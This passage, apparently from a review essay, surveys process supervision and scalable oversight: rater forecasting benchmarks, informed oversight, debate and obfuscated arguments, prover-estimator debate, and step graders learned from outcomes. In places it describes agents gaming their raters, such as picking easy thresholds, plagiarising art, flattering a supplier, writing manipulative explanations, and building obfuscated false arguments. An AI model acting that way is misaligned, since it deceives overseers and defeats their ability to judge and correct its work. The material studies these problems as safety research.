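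In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) asked models to forecast the scores of 1,173 experiments from longer projects, given the earlier experiments and results from the same project. Repeating the last score gives an average error of 0.61 on their scale, and random variation alone accounts for at least 0.21. The best models' average error was about halfway between the two.

The same models were much more impressive when they could choose experiments and see the results as they went. Opus 5.5 reached the same scores as the best human attempts with less than half the computing time, although the margin of error is wide. It seems that a model can do good research without predicting results very well, as long as it gets quick feedback. That is encouraging for research with fast, clear measurements, but less so for the slow, hard-to-measure work that process supervision was meant to help with.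 On four of the tasks, the slightly older Opus 5.0 was about as efficient as the best human attempts. When Jaffe and Sherburn withheld the scoring method from it, its efficiency fell to about half that of the best human attempts, though with so few tasks the drop could be chance.

### Agents that rate their own proposals

An agent that has read the literature and designed an experiment should know better than an outsider how likely it is to succeed. Kanke (2026) tested this in *rTaste* with six models and seven recent papers. Working alone or as a team of copies, each model read a paper, proposed five small experiments and ranked them. It also set a threshold for each result and gave the probability of passing it. A separate agent then attempted all 415 experiments, including the ones ranked last.

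Kanke scored the forecasts by the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, counting a pass as 1 and a failure as 0. The agents scored 0.192, better than the 0.240 from always forecasting the usual pass rate. But a fresh copy of the same model, which saw only the paper and the written proposals, did about equally well.

Byrnes objects that a rater lacks the context behind a proposal. Here the missing context made no measurable difference, perhaps because each proposal had to be complete enough for another agent to carry out. Most steps in a long project aren't described that fully, but a developer could require such a description for the expensive ones.

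The rankings were less useful than the forecasts. Three AI auditors judged the value of the experiments after seeing the results, and the agent's first choice matched theirs 38% of the time, compared with 20% for a random choice. However, picking the experiment the agent had written down first worked about as well. Agents tended to write down the obvious experiments first, and both they and the outside judges ranked those highly. An outside judge's first choice was less likely than a random pick to be an experiment that went beyond the paper in a way few researchers would think of. Training on such rankings could therefore make an agent more conventional.

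Whether an experiment passed was also a poor guide to its value. Four agents tested the same hypothesis about one paper, and AI reviewers judged that all four results supported it. Three of the agents set the threshold at 5 percentage points and passed, while the fourth set it at 8 and failed. An agent rewarded for correct forecasts could choose easy thresholds. When a sound experiment missed its threshold, the reviewers still found the evidence informative half the time.

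AI models produced all the labels in this study. There are no human ratings to compare them with, so agreement with the auditors may partly reflect preferences that the models share.

### Agreement between raters

Developers often check ratings by measuring how well raters agree, as the mathematics experiments did. The experts recruited by Wen and colleagues agreed with their group's majority vote 75.1% of the time, yet the majority was right less than half the time. Each expert's own vote counts toward the majority, which raises the agreement figure. Five people flipping coins would agree with their majority about 69% of the time. Still, 75.1% over 45 pairs is more than chance would readily explain. The experts seem to have shared some opinions about what makes a good idea, but those opinions didn't help them pick the better ones.

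*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) shows that agreement can be hard to get. Ten AI safety researchers scored 135 proposals written by a model. When one researcher preferred one proposal to another for the same question, colleagues agreed only 53% of the time. The researchers then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores, and agreement rose to 68% for judgments they were strongly confident about. Agreement across all the revised judgments was 49%, so discussion alone doesn't explain the rise.

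Baig and colleagues built a test of 92 pairs of proposals from the clearest cases, and they estimate human agreement on these pairs at 77%. The best model, Claude Fable 5, matched the human preferences 60% of the time. Nobody has carried out the proposals, so neither figure measures accuracy. Safety researchers often have no better standard than human agreement, because much of their work concerns risks from future systems. Some of the disagreement arose because people misread a proposal, which discussion can fix. But raters who have talked to each other, or who learned the field from the same papers, can also share a mistake.

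### Checking whether the experiment could work as a test

A rater can judge whether a proposed experiment could test its hypothesis without predicting the result. This is a judgment of validity, and the proposal contains most of the information needed to make it. In *SoundnessBench*, Ho, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models to make this judgment about 1,099 proposals, which they had reconstructed from papers submitted to a major machine learning conference, leaving out the results.

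With an ordinary prompt, the models approved 92% of the proposals whose papers the conference reviewers had rated sound, but also 74% of the unsound ones. When told to reject anything not clearly strong, they approved 36% of the sound proposals and 20% of the unsound ones. The gap between the two groups barely changed, from 18 percentage points to 16. The stricter instruction mostly made the models reject more proposals, without making them better at telling good designs from bad.

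Conference reviewers had seen the results, so some of their "unsound" ratings may reflect disappointing outcomes. Ho and colleagues therefore had 12 researchers judge 327 of the proposals without seeing the results. The models still approved 65% of the proposals these researchers considered unsound. The strongest models tested, such as GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, are several generations old, and newer ones may do better. But the result suggests that validity can be hard to judge even though judging it doesn't require a forecast.

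Revising the text can also mislead a rater. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (Li and Chen, 2026) reports a blind comparison of 26 pairs. In ten of them, a judge who read only the final descriptions rated an untested rewrite above the version that researchers had carried out. Giving the judge access to related papers didn't prevent this. Some of the rewrites may have been better ideas, but the judge had no evidence that any of them worked.

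### Running a small experiment first

Researchers who can't tell whether an idea will work often try it on a small scale. *AI Research Preference Models* (Foster, Al Omari and colleagues, 2026) compares such trials with judgment alone. Its research agent, which runs on an open model, writes 15 candidate programs at a time but has the computing time to run only one of them. The table shows the agent's average score over 20 machine learning tasks, where 1 is the best published result.

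| How the agent chose which program to run | Average score |
|---|---|
| At random | 0.684 |
| A model's judgment of the plans and code | 0.711 |
| A model's judgment after small pilot experiments | 0.729 |
| Running all 15 and keeping the best, with the extra time not counted | 0.748 |

Judgment alone achieved about 42% of the possible improvement over a random choice, and adding pilots raised this to about 70%. The pilots used part of the agent's 24 hours, so the agent that ran them started more slowly and overtook the others later. Both methods reached the unguided agent's final score in about 15 hours.

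A pilot lets the judge see some results before scoring the idea, which brings some of the risk that appeared when the MONA researchers scored loan summaries by running the next step. An idea that raises the benchmark score by exploiting a flaw in the benchmark may well look promising in the pilot too.

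## Steps the rater does not understand

AlphaGo's 37th move in its second game against Lee Sedol, in March 2016, looked like a blunder at first. Google, DeepMind's owner, put the chance of a human playing it at 1 in 10,000. According to *From games to biology and beyond* (Hassabis, 2026), the stone later turned out to be in exactly the right position to win the game. A small trial would not have shown that the move was good, because its benefit took about a hundred moves to appear.

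AlphaGo first learned from the games of human experts. It then played hundreds of thousands of games against itself, and training reinforced the strategies that won. If training had used commentators' foresight ratings instead, this move would have scored low, and moves like it would have become rarer.

The rater could instead approve strange moves. Some are excellent, including some played by humans. Lee's 78th move in the fourth game was just as improbable by Google's estimate, and he won that game. But most moves that look like blunders are blunders. Suppose an excellent strange move raises the chance of winning by 10 percentage points and a bad one lowers it by 5. Approving all of them raises the chance of winning on average only if more than a third are excellent. Training would probably lower that share, since bad moves that baffle an expert are much easier to find than good ones.

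Even the result may not show whether a puzzling step was good or a mistake. Google's *AlphaGo's ultimate challenge* (2016) describes an early AlphaGo move in the fifth game that looked like a mistake but could have been creative and effective. AlphaGo won after 280 moves, but it could have won even if the move was a mistake.

### What it costs to do without such steps

Byrnes counts the loss of moves like AlphaGo's move 37 as part of the *alignment tax*, meaning how much less an AI can do because its developers trained it safely. He imagines two companies, one that must use process supervision and one that may build the most capable system it can, and asks how much more powerful the second company's AI would be. In *Thoughts on “Process-Based Supervision” / MONA*, he concedes that we may want to rule out steps people can't follow. He also expects long audits with AI help to reduce the tax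 but not eliminate it.

Farquhar and colleagues reply, in effect, that Go is a misleading example because its reward is exactly right, so a baffling move that wins games is a good move. Where the reward may be flawed, a baffling strategy with a high score could be a good one that people never discovered, or it could have led to an unfamiliar situation in which the reward no longer measures what the designers wanted. The researchers doubt that people will always notice this question, let alone answer it correctly. They would therefore give up some brilliant strategies to get stronger evidence that the agent's actions have good effects. How much to give up depends on the stakes and on how likely training is to find each kind of strategy.

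The size of the loss is uncertain because following a strategy is easier than inventing it. Experts came to regard the 37th move as brilliant after the game was over. If an agent can explain a step well enough beforehand, a foresight rater can approve it even if no person would have thought of it. MONA permits such explanations, although Farquhar and colleagues warn that the explanations give the agent another way to mislead the rater. Byrnes expects explanations written for a high score to grow more elaborate over time and gradually become manipulative, and to become outright disinformation wherever the auditor can't check them.

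Christiano describes the same choice with a particle accelerator. An AI proposes an unusual design and supports it with a physics argument that nobody can follow. People can approve the design and see what happens, or they can refuse and permanently give up a large range of things the AI could do. Trying a Go program's move risks only a lost game, but an accelerator is expensive, and some other projects could do irreversible harm.

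### Informed oversight

To reward an action well, a rater has to know what the agent knows about it. Christiano called this difficulty the *informed oversight* problem.

His example is an agent that a developer trains to produce original art. The rater can judge whether a painting is accomplished but may not recognize a copy. Suppose an original is worth 1 and a copy 0, and the rater thinks 80% of accomplished paintings are original. The rater then gives every accomplished painting 0.8. If the agent's own attempts are accomplished half the time and get 0.3 otherwise, they average 0.55, so the agent does better by copying an accomplished painting, which gets 0.8. The rater's 80% may even have been accurate before training, but the agent can tell which paintings are copies.

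Arbital's *Informed oversight* states the requirement more formally. Let U(y) be the true worth of the agent's output y, and B(y) the score the rater gives it. An agent that maximizes B(y) will also do its best at maximizing U(y) if the rater's score is an efficient estimate from the agent's point of view. Roughly, this means that

B(y) = the average of U(y), given everything the agent knows about y.

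The rater may still be wrong about a particular painting, but the agent can't predict the direction of the error, so it can't exploit it. This condition fails for the lidar agent, which might already have known the safety rule it offered to look up.

One remedy is to let the rater see how the agent arrived at the painting. If the agent consulted an external memory, the rater can check which pictures it looked at. If training has stored the pictures in the model's weights, there is no record of which ones the agent used, and the rater would need a way to read the weights.

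A rater who is more intelligent than the agent may still be unable to judge the agent's steps. For example, an agent might solve a very large Sudoku that has many solutions and hand in only part of its answer. The rater can find solutions too, but most of them won't match the part the agent filled in, so the rater still can't tell whether that part can be completed. The agent can fix this by showing the rest of its solution. But when a picture is supposed to contain no hidden message, there is no short proof that it doesn't, although someone who finds a message can prove that the picture is bad.

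Steps differ a great deal in what an agent or a critic could show the rater:

| Step | What would show that it is good | What would show that it is bad |
|---|---|---|
| A partly filled Sudoku | The rest of the solution | Usually a long search |
| A claim in mathematics | A proof that software can check | A counterexample |
| A picture that should hide no message | Nothing short | The message and how to read it |
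| A painting that should be original | Nothing short | The painting it copies |
| AlphaGo's 37th move | Nothing short | A strong reply, if the rater can recognize one |

### A proof that people can trust without reading

In mathematics, a rater can now accept steps far beyond human ability with very little risk. On November 24, 2026, OpenAI released an AI disproof of the polynomial Hirsch conjecture, which concerns *polytopes*, the higher-dimensional relatives of the cube and the pyramid. An ant on a cube can get from any corner to any other by walking along at most three edges. A polytope's *diameter* is the largest number of edges that such a trip can require. The original Hirsch conjecture was that a polytope in d dimensions with n flat sides has a diameter of at most n − d, which for a cube is 6 − 3 = 3. Francisco Santos disproved it in 2010 with an example whose diameter is 1.05(n −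 d). The polynomial version was the weaker claim that the diameter of every polytope is at most some fixed polynomial in n and d.

In *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False and Other Big News*, Kalai (2026) recalls running an open online collaboration in 2010 that tried and failed to prove or disprove this version. The answer matters for the simplex method, a standard way of solving optimization problems, whose textbook form moves from corner to corner as the ant does.

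The optimization researcher Sophie Huiberts accepted the disproof of the polynomial Hirsch conjecture at once. "I have not looked at the proof," Huiberts writes in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!*, and explains that a certificate from Lean was enough. Lean is a program that accepts a proof only if every inference follows from fixed logical rules. It applies the same rules whether any student could make the inference or no living mathematician would have thought of it. Nobody could have confirmed the result by building an example and measuring it, because the smallest polytope in the construction has 10^(10^19) dimensions, according to an AI model Huiberts used.

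Lean checks that the proof establishes the formal statement, but a person still has to check that the formal statement means what mathematicians meant by the conjecture. If the definition of diameter were wrong, Lean would accept a valid proof of a different theorem. Reading one statement and its definitions is still much less work than reading the proof.

Checking a proof in Lean is also more reliable than ordinary reading. Tan (2026), in *A Lean formalisation of the disproof of Ramaekers's conjecture*, translated a proof by three mathematicians into Lean without AI help, and found and repaired many errors and omissions in the original. A proof that only people have checked can contain mistakes, whether a person or an AI wrote it. *OpenAI Math* (2026) catalogues 188 papers that an internal OpenAI model had produced by early October. It marks which families of results have Lean versions and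 repeats OpenAI's warning that some of the others "could have issues".

### Valid steps on the way to a proof

Lean can check whether each step in a proof is valid, but not whether an unfinished proof is likely to succeed. Before November 2026, a rater might have had to score a step toward constructing a polytope with an enormous diameter. If the conjecture had been true, no such polytope would have existed, and the step would have had little promise, except perhaps for what its failure taught. Huiberts recalls that some researchers expected the conjecture to be true, others expected it to be false, and most would not have bet either way. A panel of experts would therefore have disagreed about how promising the step was, even if Lean had confirmed that it was valid.

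Lean does offer some help with plans. A mathematician can write a proof with marked gaps, and Lean can check that the theorem would follow if the gaps were filled. If a model reduces a conjecture to three smaller claims this way, the rater knows that the reduction is valid, but one of the claims may be false or as hard to prove as the conjecture itself. Training that rewarded every valid reduction would encourage models to keep restating the problem, much as ratings of correctness can encourage a model to repeat the question.

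Most of the work that process supervision was meant for has no equivalent of Lean. No fixed rules determine whether an argument about a particle accelerator is sound, or whether it makes sense to write to the bolt supplier. A rater who can't follow the reasoning in such cases needs another kind of help.

### Critiques, smaller questions and debates

In three of the table's rows, the plagiarism, the hidden message and the Go move, there may be a short way to show that a step is bad, even though there is no short way to show that it is good. This suggests having an AI look for what is wrong with a step and list it in a *critique*. If the painter is an AI model, a second copy of that model has presumably memorized the same pictures. A developer can train the copy as a critic that names the picture a painting plagiarizes, so the rater only has to compare the two. If the critic names no picture,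 that is some evidence that the painting is original, as long as the critic searches hard and the agent has no relevant information that the critic lacks.

Iterated amplification, one of the two schemes that Shah mentioned to Ngo, relies on *decomposition* into smaller questions. For the bolt email, the rater could ask whether any dimension depends on how the supplier tempers the steel, whether the supplier publishes the temperature, and whether a reply would arrive in time to be useful. In an interview on the AI safety podcast AXRP (2021), Beth Barnes explains how to train a model this way. One model learns to imitate a person doing small tasks. A second learns to imitate a person who can hand small tasks to the first, so it can handle problems two levels deep. Repeating this many times should produce a model that behaves like a very large team in which each member answers one manageable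 question.

The team may have to be enormous. If every question splits into ten, six levels of splitting produce a million questions. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains why such numbers are hard to avoid. An AI may reach an answer by a short computation that only an AI can judge, while the version a person could judge is too long for even the AI to write out.

*Debate*, the other scheme, is meant to give the benefit of the whole tree while examining very little of it. Each debater attacks the other's weakest claim. That claim becomes the next question, then a part of it does, and so on until the dispute is about something a person can judge directly. In the example above, this takes six rounds instead of a million questions. Debate works if a false answer always rests on a false claim somewhere and the honest debater can find the way to it.

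The purpose is for people to understand more than they did before. In *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness*, Sam Bowman of Anthropic describes the hope that people will rely on an answer only when it rests on a discussion in which a person fully understood why it was correct. This standard is stricter than the one the Lean certificate meets, and it would exclude any step whose justification is too long or strange for a person to understand.

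### Arguments whose flaw nobody can find

In 2020, Barnes and Christiano reported on tests of debate in which people played both the debaters and the judge. The questions were about physics, including one on icebergs and one on a ball on a string. Dishonest debaters found several tricks, and the researchers found answers to most of them. One trick was to say something ambiguous and later claim to have meant whatever was convenient. The researchers let the opponent question a saved copy of the debater, which didn't know how the debate had continued. A dishonest debater then had to settle on one meaning in advance or risk contradicting the copy.

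Barnes and Christiano had no answer to a trick that *Debate update* calls an *obfuscated argument*. This is a long argument that reaches a false conclusion through only a few wrong steps. Both debaters know the conclusion is false, but neither knows which steps are wrong.

Their simplest illustration uses RSA-2048, a number with 617 digits. Quick tests show that it is a product of smaller numbers, but they don't reveal the factors. To argue that it has no factors, a dishonest debater picks a number X and claims that there is no factor below X and none above X. At least one of these claims must be false, but the honest debater can't say which without finding a factor, and that is far too hard. Splitting either claim into smaller ranges doesn't help, because the honest debater faces the same problem at every level.

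A judge might still see through this argument. The honest debater can explain that testing whether a number has factors is much easier than finding them, so failing to find a mistake is weak evidence for one argument and strong evidence for the other. In the physics debates, false arguments were harder to tell apart from honest ones. To build one, a debater picks a supporting claim that is probably true if the overall answer is right and has about an even chance of being true if the answer is wrong. The claim should also be substantial enough to exploit if it is false. The debater argues for it, then repeats the procedure. After enough rounds, a debater with a wrong answer has several useful false claims to build on, without having to know which ones they are.

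A judge who checks steps at random will usually miss a single error in a long argument. Suppose an argument has 1,000 steps, all of which must be right, and the judge has time to check 20. If exactly one step is wrong, the judge has a 2% chance of finding it. Otherwise, the false argument looks just like a correct one. The honest debater can say only that each step has a 0.1% chance of being the wrong one, and a dishonest opponent of a correct argument can say the same.

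The judge does much better when a few mistakes can't make an argument's conclusion false. Suppose the conclusion can be false only if at least 100 of the 1,000 steps are wrong. Then, if it is false, 20 random checks will find a wrong step at least 88% of the time (1 − 0.9^20 ≈ 0.88). Barnes and Christiano conclude that people can trust an argument if it is short enough to search for a single mistake, or robust enough that only many mistakes could overturn it. They believe many important decisions don't have arguments of either kind.

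Honest experts often can't write out an argument whose every step a layperson could check, even when years of experience give them good reason to be 90% confident in the answer. The 37th move is an example. A strong player could perhaps have learned to feel that the stone was well placed, but proving it would have meant covering a vast number of possible replies. In the honest physics arguments that Barnes and Christiano drew up, fewer than half of the branches already contained around 30 questions, and the judge often had to be at least 99% sure of an answer at the bottom for the honest side to win. They thought this was probably too much to ask of a judge.

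An agent could therefore defend a bad step with a thousand-page technical case, and a critic with exactly the same knowledge might be able to say only that something in it must be wrong. The rater then has to reject long technical cases in general, including those for excellent proposals, or accept them in general. The Go commentators would have faced the same dilemma.

### Prover-estimator debate

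*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Jonah Brown-Cohen, Geoffrey Irving and Georgios Piliouras, 2025) proposes a way around the problem by giving the two debaters different jobs. The *prover* breaks its claim into smaller claims, as before. The *estimator* gives the probability that each smaller claim is true, and doesn't have to say which is false. The prover can then challenge an estimate, and the debate continues with that smaller claim.

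In the RSA example, the estimator can give a middling probability to both of the prover's claims. The prover gains only by showing that one of these probabilities is wrong, for instance because there is no factor below X. But a prover who doesn't know where the factors lie can't show this. The dishonest debater now has to solve the hard problem it could previously leave to an honest opponent. Brown-Cohen and his co-authors prove that, under certain conditions, an honest debater can win using about as much computation as its opponent.

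The most important condition is *stability*. An honest prover needs an argument whose conclusion doesn't change much when the estimates for the smaller claims are slightly off. The 1,000-step argument fails this test even if every step is correct. If the estimator gives each step 99.9% instead of 100%, and treats the steps as independent, the probability of the conclusion falls to

0.999^1000 ≈ 0.37.

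A true conclusion then looks more likely to be false than true. The prover would need a different argument, perhaps one with several separate lines of evidence, so that a small doubt about one of them matters little.

The protocol makes it harder to win with a false answer, but it also rejects some true ones. Whether that is a good trade depends on how many of the questions people care about have stable arguments, which we can't learn from a theorem. Engineering decisions may often have them, since engineers like to confirm a stress calculation with a physical test. Long chains of deduction usually don't, although in mathematics Lean can check them instead. The theorem also assumes that the person judges the smallest questions well, and it shows only what debaters could do, which a training algorithm might not teach them.

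### Experiments with assisted judges

Experiments on critiques have gone fairly well. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022), William Saunders and colleagues at OpenAI trained a language model to criticize summaries of texts. People who saw its critiques found about 50% more flaws than people who didn't. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024), Nat McAleese and colleagues trained a model to criticize computer code. On code with naturally occurring mistakes, raters preferred the model's critiques to those of human reviewers 63% of the time. The model also reported bugs that didn't exist. People working with it reported fewer of these and caught about as many real bugs as the model did alone, which is a good reason to keep a person involved.

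The results for debate are more mixed. Alicia Parrish and colleagues (2022) had people answer hard questions about a text after reading short arguments for two opposing answers, and the arguments made no real difference to accuracy. Longer exchanges worked better in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), by Julian Michael and colleagues, in which judges answered questions about stories they weren't allowed to read. Either two people who had the story argued for different answers, or a single adviser argued for one answer, which was wrong half the time. Judges were right 84% of the time after a debate and 74% after hearing one adviser.

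Akbir Khan and colleagues (2024) used language models as the debaters in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*. Human judges chose the right answer 88% of the time, compared with 60% without help. Judges also identified the truth more often when the researchers made the debaters more persuasive. This is encouraging because training is likely to make debaters persuasive even if no one intends it.

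These judges lacked information, though, not ability. Anyone who can read a story can understand a quotation from it, so an honest debater could often settle the matter by finding the right passage. Someone who rates the bolt email without having followed the project is in a similar position, and debate may well help there. The Go commentators, however, could already see the whole board. Neither reading experiment shows whether a debate could have helped them understand what the stone was for.

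Measuring the judges' accuracy in the experiments also required questions with known answers. Developers don't have such answers for the steps that matter most, so they can't easily tell whether assistance has made a rater better informed or only more confident.

The commentators would probably have approved of the 37th move if AlphaGo had shown them its estimate of how likely the move was to lead to a win. AlphaGo chose its moves using such estimates and had already beaten Lee once, so they would have had good reason to trust it. But AlphaGo had learned to make these estimates from the results of games it played against itself, so a rater who relied on them would have been passing on a judgment learned from outcomes.

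## AI graders whose step scores are learned from outcomes

AlphaGo learned to evaluate positions from finished games, and many AI graders learn to score steps in much the same way. Such a grader's standard for a good step may come from the results of thousands of earlier tasks, even though its scores look like foresight ratings because it reads only the work so far. The table lists five sources for that standard, starting with the one that depends least on results.

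| Source of the step scores | How results enter |
|---|---|
| Human step labels | The raters may know the correct answer |
| A general model asked to judge | Its earlier training may have used results |
| A model shown the correct answer | It judges each step with the answer in view |
| Rollouts | The score is the success rate of continuations |
| A model trained on final results alone | Results are its only training signal |

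### Judges that have the answer

A grading model that is given the answer can catch errors it would otherwise miss. *A Survey of Process Reward Models* (2025) lists one method, SPARE, that labels steps automatically using a reference solution. But a grader that already has the answer may undervalue steps that search for it.

Wu, Kuang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Outcome Rewards*, measured this with an agent that searches the web. They gave the same model 50 questions with different amounts of help:

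| What the model received | Correct answers | Average number of turns |
|---|---|---|
| The question | 46% | 17.7 |
| The question and key pieces of evidence | 82% | 3.5 |
| The question, the evidence and the answer | 96% | 2.4 |

Most of those 17.7 turns look unnecessary to a model that has the evidence, but an agent without it needs them. When trained to imitate the informed model directly, the agent searched too little and did worse than after ordinary outcome training.

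They therefore gave the informed model a smaller role. The final result determines whether training encourages or discourages a run. In failed runs, the software multiplies the penalty on each step by

(probability that the agent takes the step) / (probability that the informed model takes it),

up to a cap slightly above 1. If the informed model is twice as likely as the agent to take a certain step, the penalty for that step is halved. After 100 training updates, this agent did at least as well as one that had 200 updates on outcomes alone. The step scores made outcome training faster, and the outcome still set its direction.

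### Rollout labels

Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Math-Shepherd*, define a good step as one that has the potential to lead to the correct answer. They measure that potential by finishing the solution several times:

1. A model writes a solution to a problem with a known answer, and software splits the solution into steps.
2. For each step, another model, called the *completer*, reads the problem and the solution up to that point and writes eight continuations.
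3. Software compares the eight final answers with the correct one.
4. The *soft label* for the step is the share of continuations that succeed. The *hard label* is 1 if any of them succeeds and 0 if none does.
5. The labels train a process reward model, which can then score new steps without running any continuations.

Suppose one step contains an arithmetic slip, but the completer corrects it and reaches the right answer in 6 of 8 continuations, so the step's soft label is 0.75. Another step is valid but starts down a difficult route, and the completer reaches the right answer in only 2 of 8 continuations, so its soft label is 0.25. A rater judging validity would score the second step higher. The hard label is 1 for both steps.

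A stronger completer might raise the second label to 0.90 even if the step stayed the same. The label estimates the position's value, which depends on which completer continues the solution, unlike the step's validity. To get the step's promise, a developer has to subtract the previous position's label from the step's own label. If the completer succeeded 80% of the time before the slip and 15% of the time before the difficult step, the slip has a promise of −0.05 and the difficult step has a promise of +0.10. Promise happens to agree with validity here, but it doesn't for a true but useless line.

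Eight continuations are also a small sample. If the completer recovers from an error 10% of the time, the chance that at least one of eight continuations succeeds is 1 − 0.9^8, or about 57%, so with hard labels the error will usually be labeled a good step. *Math-Shepherd* compared hard labels from four continuations with human labels for 160 steps and found that they matched 86% of the time. Running more continuations improved the soft labels but made the hard labels less accurate, because the completer had more chances to recover from a bad step.

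The labels were much less accurate when the researchers removed the questions that the 160 steps came from from the completer's training data. They conclude that a completer should ideally train on the questions beforehand, which is easy for school mathematics but impossible for a new aircraft part. Labeling the bolt email this way would also mean finishing the three-day project eight times and testing eight parts.

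Even in mathematics, running continuations takes a lot of computing time. *Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision* (2024) reduces this with a binary search for the first mistake. The search starts by running continuations from the middle of a solution. If any succeeds, the search moves to the second half, and otherwise to the first half. For a 16-step solution with eight continuations per check, this takes about 32 continuations instead of the 128 needed to check every step. The search can go wrong if a continuation recovers from a mistake in the first half.

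Training with rewards from a grader that learned from these labels raised a 7-billion-parameter model's score on GSM8K from 77.9% to 84.1%, while rewards from a model trained on final answers raised it to 81.8%. The grader also detected an error in a solution to a Hungarian school exam question, which wrongly added six 18s to get 90. Its score dropped from 0.99 to 0.53 at that step, whereas the model trained on final answers preferred this solution to a correct one.

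A grader that explains its verdicts may also have learned its standard from outcomes, though a developer reading the explanations might not guess that. *StepWiser* (2025) trains a judge to reason about each step before scoring it, but the judge's training labels depend on verified final answers.

### Step scores from final results alone

*Implicit process rewards* require neither step labels nor rollouts. The method in *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels* (2024) starts with two copies of a language model and trains only one of them. The score of a whole solution y is

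score(y) = β log [P_trained(y) / P_frozen(y)],

where P is the probability that a copy would write y, and β sets the scale. Training raises the score of solutions with the right answer and lowers the score of the rest. Because the probability of a text is the product of the probabilities of its parts, the logarithm splits into one term per step:

score(step) = β log [P_trained(step, given earlier steps) / P_frozen(step, given earlier steps)].

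If β = 1 and the trained copy assigns the three steps of a solution 2, 0.5 and 3 times the probability that the frozen copy does, the step scores are 0.69, −0.69 and 1.10, which add up to 1.10. Training adjusted only the total. Nobody marked the second step as bad, and its low score reflects the kinds of steps that appeared in failed solutions. Adding step labels from *Math-Shepherd* to the training data brought no improvement, which makes sense if rollouts supply much the same information.

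A fixed grader becomes less reliable as the agent starts writing new kinds of solutions. To address this, PRIME, a method described in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), updates the grader during training. For each batch of solutions, software checks the final answers and trains the grader on the results. The agent's training then combines the step scores with the outcome rewards. PRIME works only if each result is either right or wrong. *Agentic Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Step Rewards* (2025) extends the idea to other agent tasks by training the grader on comparisons between whole runs.

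### Reward shaping

Rewarding an agent for each step gives it the same goal as rewarding it for the result, provided each reward is the change in value at that step. In the aircraft project, suppose the value is 0.60 at the start and a grader updates it after the first morning and again after the design is finished. After the test, the value is 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail.

| Run | Values | Step rewards | Total |
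|---|---|---|---|
| Steady progress, then a pass | 0.60, 0.63, 0.80, 1 | 0.03, 0.17, 0.20 | 0.40 |
| A bad start, then a pass | 0.60, 0.50, 0.70, 1 | −0.10, 0.20, 0.30 | 0.40 |
| A good start, then a fail | 0.60, 0.63, 0.30, 0 | 0.03, −0.33, −0.30 | −0.60 |

Each intermediate value is added once and subtracted once, so it cancels. This leaves the result minus 0.60, and subtracting the same number from every run can't change which strategy is best.

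Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell proved the general version in 1999. Their *reward shaping* theorem lets a designer choose any function Φ of the situation and add

γΦ(s') − Φ(s)

to the ordinary reward for a step from situation s to s', where γ is the discount factor. If Φ is zero once the task is over, the best policy stays the same. Φ can be a good estimate of value, in which case it speeds up learning, or a bad one, in which case it may slow learning down.

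Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, prove a similar result for graders that score advantage. If an agent's step rewards are the advantages of actions under some other policy, such as the completer's, then

total expected step reward = expected outcome of the agent − expected outcome of the other policy.

The last term doesn't depend on what the agent does, so the agent's best strategy is the same as under outcome supervision, however weak the completer is.

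A grader of this kind speeds up outcome training, including the learning of hacks, but doesn't replace it. Suppose again that the flattering phrase in the bolt email raises the chance of a passing part from 63% to 70%. Detecting that difference reliably from outcomes alone would take roughly 700 finished projects with each wording. A grader that has learned the effect from earlier projects gives the flattering email 0.10 and the plain one 0.03 on the first morning, even if nobody approves of the flattery or knows about it.

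### When step scores change the goal

The guarantee covers only changes in value, not the values themselves. Jia and colleagues illustrate this with a two-stage task. In a version with aircraft parts, an agent chooses design A or design B and then finishes it well or badly. Design A is worth 1 if finished well and 0 if finished badly, while design B is worth 2/3 if finished well and 1/2 if finished badly. The completer always chooses A and finishes any design badly, so its rollouts give A a value of 0 and B a value of 1/2.

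| Plan | True reward | Total of raw values | Total of advantages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design A, finished well | 1 | 0 + 1 = 1 | 0 + 1 = 1 |
| Design B, finished well | 2/3 | 1/2 + 2/3 = 7/6 | 1/2 + 1/6 = 2/3 |

An agent that adds up the raw values chooses B and loses a third of the possible reward, but it chooses A if it uses the advantages instead. Rollout labels are raw values, so a developer who uses them directly as rewards at each step has no guarantee that the agent is still working toward the same goal.

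Short-sighted training also breaks the equivalence. Choosing B gives an immediate reward of 1/2 and choosing A gives none, so an agent that ignores later rewards picks B even if its scores are advantages. It has learned which design is better for a completer that does poor work. This restricts the agent to plans the completer can complete, but some of those plans may be hacks, as the MONA experiments showed when a frozen model's decisions supplied the approval. If the developer replaces the completer with the latest version of the agent, the restriction gradually disappears. Once the agent can finish both designs well, rollouts give A a value of 1 and B only 2/3, and the agent learns to choose A in the next round of short-sighted training.

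Errors in the grader matter in different ways. If the software scores positions, pays the differences and still pays the real result at the end, even large errors cancel. If the grader scores each step separately, nothing makes the errors cancel. For step scores that approximate advantage, Jia and colleagues bound the loss from grader error by

2 × H × √C × e,

where H is the number of steps, e is the typical error of a score, and C measures how much more often a strategy could take some step than that step appears in the data used to fit the grader. With 20 steps, C = 4 and an error of only 0.01, the bound is 0.8 on a scale where the best possible result is 1. It is a worst case, and the actual loss may be far smaller. But a success rate from eight rollouts can easily be off by 0.15, and an agent in training tends to find the steps where a grader errs in its favor.

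Some methods adjust rewards without guaranteeing that the best policy stays the same. *AttnSR* (2026) traces which earlier steps an agent's model attends to as it finishes a task, then distributes an extra reward or penalty among those steps according to the result. On a set of simulated household tasks, success rose from 91.2% to 97.1%. The size of the extra reward depends partly on how concentrated the model's attention is, so two successful runs can earn different totals, and the paper acknowledges that the best policy may change.

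### How much step scores can speed up learning

If outcome-derived scores mainly save time, their value depends on how much time they save. Many researchers expected outcome supervision to need far more data than step supervision on long tasks. A task with 20 steps and two options at each has over a million possible trajectories, but only 40 combinations of step and option. Learning from total rewards seemed to require examples of most trajectories, while learning from step rewards seemed to require examples of only most combinations.

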